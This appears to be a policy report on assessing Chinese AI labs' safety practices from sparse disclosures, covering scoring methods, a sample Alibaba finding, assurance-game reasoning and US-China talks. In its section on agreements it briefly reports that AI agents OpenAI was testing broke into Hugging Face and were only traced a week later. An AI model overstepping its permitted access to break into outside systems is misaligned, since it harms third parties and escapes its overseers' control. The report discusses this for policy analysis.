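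The share of serious testers that publish is probably higher for recent flagships, and it appears to be rising. When Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all published some safety findings that autumn. If half of serious testers published, silence would lower the estimated chance that a company tests seriously from 40% to 25%. Publishing nothing about a flagship should therefore count against a company more in 2027 than it did in 2025.

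When few companies publish, the result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. With r at 10%, an assessor who starts at 70% ends at about 68%, and one who starts at 40% ends at about 38%, so they disagree almost as much as before. To settle it, they need other evidence, such as outside tests, past incidents or what former employees say.

The assumption that careless developers never publish is too strong. If 10% of them published, the same share as the serious testers in the second case, silence would not change the estimate of 40%. This could easily happen if the assessor counted general statements that any company can make, such as DeepSeek's assurance, reported by Mint, that it tests its models. An assessor should count only disclosures that a careless company would struggle to produce, such as a dated report that describes the tests and gives the scores.

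### Three ways to score a missing answer

An index has to decide how to treat questions a company doesn't answer. It can score a missing answer as zero, leave it out of the average, or give a range of scores from the worst possible answer to the best. The choice can change which company ranks first. In this invented scorecard, Company A answers all five questions and Company B answers two. Each answer earns between 0 and 4 points.

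| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1 | 0 |
| Tests before release | 2 | No answer |
| Outside testing | 0 | No answer |
| Incident response | 3 | 3 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | No answer |
| Average, missing answers scored as zero | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average, missing answers left out | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Range of possible averages | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.0 |

Company A leads under the first method and Company B under the second. The third doesn't produce a winner.

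Scoring blanks as zero encourages companies to answer, because an answer can only help their score. Grossman's buyers similarly assume the worst of a silent seller, but here the assessor imposes that assumption. The drawback is that if Company A admits it has no outside testing and Company B leaves the question blank, both get zero. Something similar happened to Z.ai in the AI Safety Index.

Leaving blanks out is the worst of the three methods because it rewards selective answers. If Company A withdrew its answer on outside testing, its average would rise from 1.4 to 1.75. If it answered only the question on incident response, it would get 3.0. Milgrom predicted this behaviour for a salesman who can choose what to report, but an assessor who leaves blanks out doesn't apply the suspicion that would restrain the salesman.

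A range is the most accurate, but it can be too wide to be useful. An assessor can narrow it with evidence. For example, if similar companies never scored above 2 on the three questions Company B skipped, Company B's likely range would be 0.6 to 1.8. That range still includes Company A's 1.4, so the assessor should report that the two can't be ranked.

The right method depends on what the score is for. Scoring silence as zero is fair when the score measures disclosure, or when a customer has made answers a condition of buying. The range is better for judging safety practice. A publisher who wants a single headline figure for an index could print the lower end of the range and label it "demonstrated so far".

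### A sample finding on Alibaba

A written finding can separate things that a grade combines. This one covers Alibaba and its Qwen4-Max model as of early December 2026. "High" confidence means that the assessor expects to be right at least nine times in ten, "moderate" about seven times in ten, and "low" only slightly more often than by guessing.

- Documented: Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights. It described the safeguards it had added in training, which Singh reported, and said that its own evaluations had found no evidence of significant help with dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức. Confidence is high that Alibaba made these statements. Assessors found no published safety framework in June, and confidence is moderate that there is still none.
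- Shown by tests: The available evidence includes no independent test of Qwen4-Max for dangerous capabilities. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that the safety results come from Alibaba's own tests and that nobody has independently verified them. Tests of older Qwen models are a weak guide to this one. Confidence in any claim about how the model behaves under attack is low.
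- Inferred: Alibaba probably tested the model for at least some dangerous capabilities, because it reported a conclusion from such tests and has people to run them. The Future of Life Institute credits it with safety work by both the Qwen team and a company-wide security team. Confidence is moderate. Confidence that the tests were thorough enough to support Alibaba's conclusion is low.
- Unknown: The available sources don't reveal which tests Alibaba ran, what the model scored, how much help would count as significant, or whether anyone could have stopped the launch. It is also unclear whether the smaller open versions will go through the same tests. Confidence is high that the news coverage leaves these questions open, and moderate that Alibaba hasn't answered them elsewhere.

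This finding supports neither the claim that Alibaba doesn't test its models for dangerous capabilities nor the claim that it tested Qwen4-Max and found it safe.

The finding is still useful for making decisions. A bank considering Qwen4-Max could ask for the evaluation report before signing a contract. A researcher could prepare to test the smaller versions as soon as Alibaba releases their weights.

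### Common errors

The most common error is to treat a lack of evidence as proof that a company does nothing. Transformer's article on DeepSeek's V3.2 first conceded that the company might have run safety tests without publishing them. By the end, it referred to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence" and used this to argue for urgent international agreements. A writer can come to treat a guess as fact even after stating the doubt clearly. The opposite error is to ignore silence. Silence is usually some evidence that a company does less safety work, and the arithmetic above gives a way to estimate how strong that evidence is.

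Another error is to treat a promise as safety practice. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a framework two years later. A framework is more specific than a signature, but it is also a promise. In December 2025, Cumming wrote for the institute that companies' safety practices still fell far short despite their public commitments. The companies reviewed included American ones with detailed frameworks. DeepSeek's new policy should likewise be treated as a promise until there is evidence that the company has applied it.

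Assessors also judge foreign and domestic companies by different standards, often without noticing. They can check for this by swapping the names. An American reader who takes DeepSeek's failure to answer a survey as a sign of recklessness should ask what they made of Anthropic's failure to answer one in July 2025. Someone who accepts Anthropic's tests of a Z.ai model should be willing to accept Z.ai's tests of Claude if the methods were as good. Swapping the names can also reveal leniency toward Chinese companies. Few assessors would accept an American company's compliance with consumer law in place of a safety framework, so they shouldn't accept a Chinese company's regulatory filing as a substitute either.

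### Facts that would move the judgement most

A new fact is valuable if it is much more likely to appear when a company tests seriously than when it doesn't. The silent developer in the worked example had about a 38% chance of being a serious tester. If it signs another safety pledge, and 90% of serious testers and 80% of other developers would do the same, the estimate rises only to about 40%. If it instead publishes a detailed test report dated before launch, which 10% of serious testers and 1% of the others would produce, the odds become ten times as high and the estimate rises to about 86%. These percentages are also invented, but they show why one good document can be stronger evidence than many pledges.

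The most informative document from Alibaba would be the internal evaluation behind its statement on dangerous tasks, including the questions, the scores and the threshold at which it would have held the model back. An embarrassing result would be especially credible, as Z.ai's admissions in the survey were. Testimony from a named employee who ran the tests, or who asked to run them and was refused, could change the estimate almost as much, in either direction.

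Z.ai's policy on notifying regulators implies that the company has a written limit for unacceptable risk, which is the key document in its case. If Z.ai published a version dated before the release of GLM-5.3, outsiders could compare the limit with the model's hacking scores and judge whether the release was consistent with it.

A Chinese law requiring AI developers to publish test results would change what silence shows about every company. Ding and Anderson report that China's top economic planner said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. It isn't clear whether these will require anyone to publish test results. If they did, and 99% of serious testers complied, a company's silence would lower the estimated chance that it tests seriously from the original 40% to less than 1%.

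## What international agreements on AI safety can rest on

Rival developers and foreign governments that consider slowing their own work have to guess what labs abroad will do in the meantime, and they could lose their lead if they guess wrong. They can't avoid this uncertainty by choosing a different model, as a bank can when it can't find out how Alibaba tested one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

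American developers have written this worry into their policies. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a promise to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a clause about less careful rivals.

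Companies have a sensible reason for such clauses, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the clauses also make a framework harder to rely on. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on its estimate of its competitors, an estimate that outsiders can't see. If it overestimates a Chinese lab's progress, it may keep going when it didn't need to.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but a global slowdown would need Chinese participation on terms that others can verify.

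How much China matters to a pause in AI development depends on its length. American and British government tests in mid-2026 mostly put the best open Chinese models four to eight months behind. If every American developer had paused for two months, Chinese developers would probably still have been behind, but a year would have given them time to catch up. For a short pause, American companies mainly needed assurance about each other. The gap may have narrowed since, particularly in hacking, if Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 are right.

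### The assurance problem

In an assurance game, each player will cooperate if it is sure the other will, but not otherwise. The table shows an example with invented payoffs, listing the United States' payoff first in each cell and China's second.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by matching China's choice. It gets 4 rather than 3 by restraining itself when China does, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when China races. The same holds for China. Both countries prefer joint restraint to a race, but they can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

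Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice only if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

An American government that thinks Chinese restraint is 50% likely will therefore race, but it will hold back if better evidence raises its estimate to 80%.

An agreement can survive a good deal of suspicion if cheating is detected quickly. If inspectors would notice a Chinese breach within weeks, the United States could resume its own work before losing much. Restraint that China doesn't reciprocate might then be worth 1.5 to the United States instead of 0, and it would need to be only one-third sure that China would reciprocate.

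The evidence also has to be visible to both sides. If China privately intends not to race but believes the United States doesn't know this, it should expect the United States to race, and may race itself. Internal evaluations, like those an anonymous source attributed to DeepSeek, can make a model safer but can reassure only people who know about them.

Better information alone won't help if either side would rather win than stop together. If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would also need penalties or the prospect of retaliation.

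A government that regards its lead in AI as protection will hesitate to give it up for a pause, even one it can verify. Some American statements suggest that the United States sees its lead this way. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). In November, he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

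The table also treats each country as one player, but Washington and Beijing would each have to bind several competing companies. China's filing rules don't cover models used only internally, so Beijing would need another way to enforce a limit on training.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described the meeting more as preparation than as an attempt to produce results. The Carnegie Endowment attributed the meeting's failure to mismatched expectations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

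Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended what AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called a two-year freeze. He and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

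The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks, under the mechanism that also deals with tariffs. The dialogue therefore has powerful chairmen, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. But this arrangement also makes it easier for either side to trade safety for something else, and a dispute over tariffs could delay work on AI.

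After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI and the dates for the next exchange differ slightly. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026".

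Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he planned to take this up in Shenzhen, around the time of the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected, but Xi and Trump still met on 19 November. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

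Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

It is unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report published beforehand by Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were under way. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the two sides should talk about next. By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th. That would be a little unusual, since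 both issued statements after Geneva, but it doesn't show that anyone cancelled the meeting. Washington could also argue that the discussions in Shenzhen satisfied its looser wording.

### What each kind of agreement needs to know

The possible agreements differ greatly in how much each government has to know about the other's labs.

| Agreement | What each side needs to know about the other | Position in early December 2026 |
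|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Very little in advance | Agreed in September |
| Human control of military decisions | How the other's armed forces use AI | Agreed in November, according to Bessent |
| Common definitions of serious risk | What the other side means by the same words | Proposed for the November talks |
| Shared test methods | How the other side builds, runs and scores its tests | Bessent expects an exchange |
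| Conditions for release | Whether developers ran the tests before launch and acted on the results | Suggested by outside commentators |
| Limits on training | How much computing power each lab has and what it is doing with it | No known negotiation |

A hotline is the easiest agreement to reach because neither side has to believe anything about the other's safety practice. But a government can only pass on what it knows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In the week between, the US government could not have warned China about an American model, even with a working hotline.

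Chinese companies already have to report some incidents to the authorities, but an agent that escapes onto a single foreign server might not meet the reporting thresholds in the 2025 practice guide. Reporting is even harder with open-weight models. If criminals carry out an attack with a DeepSeek model downloaded to their own computers, DeepSeek and the Chinese government may not know about it before the victims do.

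EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar gaps: which events each side must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what follows if it doesn't. The post argued that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of reported cases. A hotline that also collected near misses would therefore be much more useful than one reserved for disasters.

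The military understanding is much harder to check. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. The understanding may hold anyway, because neither army wants a machine to start a war by mistake. That interest doesn't extend to commercial AI, where a developer can profit by skipping a test.

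Sharing test methods requires more openness. Shanghai AI Lab already uses the British institute's evaluation software, which gives the two sides a practical start. They could agree on tasks, time limits and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and then run joint or parallel tests. Cyber tests would suit this best. A full set of biological test questions could show someone which knowledge matters for a weapon, so the two sides might share only scoring rules and examples. Each side would also worry that detailed results would reveal what its best models can do.

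In a commentary, Abiri proposed next addressing what developers must do before they release a system. This would require evidence about individual companies. A dated test report, deposited with a trusted body before launch, would show that a developer had tested its system without immediately revealing the results to competitors. The rule would also need a fixed threshold. If both countries used DeepSeek's tiers, which are defined relative to competitors, each careless release in one country could lower the requirements in the other.

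Verifying limits on training takes the most information, and no published framework supplies it. A developer may promise in its framework to halt development at a threshold, but a foreign government also has to know that no larger project is running elsewhere. Inspectors would have to locate the large data centres, count their chips, and get enough access to records to distinguish training a new model from running existing ones for customers. They would also have to check the later stages of training. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from those stages alone, so a limit on the first stage would have missed them.

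American companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported milestones do not give foreign governments access, and no Chinese developer signed. The use of auditors could still be a model for an agreement between the United States and China, because each country could license its own auditors and let the other examine how they work.

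### European powers over foreign developers

The European Union can demand information without a treaty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including against foreign companies that offer them in Europe. It can request a developer's documentation, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

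Open-source models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's duties, but not if they pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If a DeepSeek or Qwen model exceeded that threshold, the European Commission could ask for the evaluations behind its release. This would be the most direct legal way for an authority outside China to learn about a Chinese lab's safety practice. There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission using these powers on a Chinese developer, though an information request could remain private.

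The Commission's powers have limits. A company that finds Europe unprofitable can leave, and withdrawing a model from the market doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, which could delay a company's answer or give it an excuse not to answer. And the Commission has to keep commercial secrets, so it might learn that a lab's tests were good without being able to show Washington why. Even so, a public decision by the Commission that a developer had met its duties would give others stronger evidence than the developer's own framework.

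### China's proposed world organisation

China prefers a wider forum, and at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinating rules between governments. Training officials or sharing open models requires almost no knowledge of what happens inside Alibaba or Anthropic, so countries could cooperate on these without a way to verify safety practices in each other's labs.

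The organisation could become more relevant to safety if its members agreed on common tests or a register of incidents. If it inspected companies, other governments would question its independence because its host country is home to several of them, and the United States is unlikely to take part. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. His "joint guardrails" are consistent with that position only if they remain bilateral.

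Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to be heard in the bilateral talks, because people everywhere would bear the consequences of unsafe models. It also quoted a Californian state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could act before the federal government. California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so it could compare its rules with Chinese ones without a federal agreement, but it couldn't commit the United States to restraint.

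### Export controls and the loss of access

Outsiders learn much of what they know about Chinese models by downloading them. The export ban that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 could end this for the models that matter most. Barring a Chinese company from exporting a model because it is too good at attacking infrastructure would make the model harder for foreign criminals to get, but would also prevent CAISI and the British institute from testing it. The US government might then know less about Chinese capabilities in 2027 than it did in 2026.

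The United States has also tried to control models. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open ones. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. Chinese evaluators still have poor access to American models, because the leading American companies keep their best weights private and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China. A Chinese official would therefore find it harder to check an American company's safety claim than an American would to check DeepSeek's.

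Chip controls may also reduce what outsiders can see of Chinese labs' training. When a Chinese lab trains a model in a rented data centre abroad, the operator knows roughly how many chips the lab uses and for how long. The American restrictions of 16 November may slow such training, but they also give labs a reason to move it to Chinese sites. For anyone who hopes to verify a limit on training later, the lost visibility outweighs the slowdown, though the restrictions may be worthwhile for a government that mainly wants to preserve its lead.

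Each government could solve part of this problem with a narrow exception that lets developers give restricted models to a few named institutes in the other country. The institutes would test the models on computers without an internet connection, then return or delete the weights. The developer's government would have to trust the institute not to copy the model. It could reduce the risk of copying by keeping the weights in its own country and inviting the foreign testers to work there.

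The Carnegie Endowment rejects both "chips for safety" deals, which would relax chip controls in return for safety promises, and any grand bargain to end the competition. The assurance problem is one good reason for caution, because one side would exchange hardware it can't take back for promises that nobody can yet verify.

### Whether common frameworks are necessary

Supporters of the dialogue argue that a shared language for risk makes cooperation feasible. In its post, Yuyuan Tantian asks how the two countries could coordinate if they disagree about what a major risk is, or which behaviour shows that a model is seriously out of control. Bessent told CNBC in September that he hoped for a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

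International agreements on AI safety can build on existing overlap, since China's Framework 3.0 and DeepSeek's policy already cover several of the same risks as Western documents. Unofficial work has gone on longer than the government talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates the university centre's work with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, back to October 2019.

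However, shared terms can hide disagreement. If one delegation takes "AI safety" to mean controlling information and the other takes it to mean preventing loss of control, both can sign the same sentence and expect different things. A list of worked cases would test agreement better. Each side could decide separately whether a given incident would require a call on the hotline, then compare answers.

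A more suspicious view is that earlier talks served mainly to gather information. The Geneva talks partly fit this view, since Chinese diplomats could listen to American experts describe the risks that worried them without revealing much about Chinese labs. But an assurance game also requires each side to learn about the other. Gathering information becomes a problem when only one side learns, or when the information helps a country compete but not judge whether its rival is holding back. The two countries could avoid most of this by each filling out the same test report for one of its models and exchanging the completed reports.

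Even willing governments may lack the people and powers to evaluate each other's claims. China has no body with a clear duty to test frontier models before release. CAISI has tested Chinese models with some skill, but downloading weights is much easier than inspecting a foreign data centre, and CAISI has no authority inside Chinese companies. Even a signed agreement could therefore stall because nobody was able to carry it out. Each government could start building this capacity at home without a treaty.

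An agreement about released models could do without common safety frameworks if testers on both sides agreed in advance on what counts as passing. If they find that a model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's network, it makes little difference whether its developer calls the limit a red line or a critical threshold. Some people therefore consider common frameworks unnecessary as long as results can be checked. Their argument is persuasive for open models, which anyone can test, but weaker for closed models and weakest for those still in training, because by the time outsiders can measure the result, the developer has already taken the risk. For unreleased models, each government would need to see what the labs do internally, and a framework would at least give inspectors a list of promises to check.
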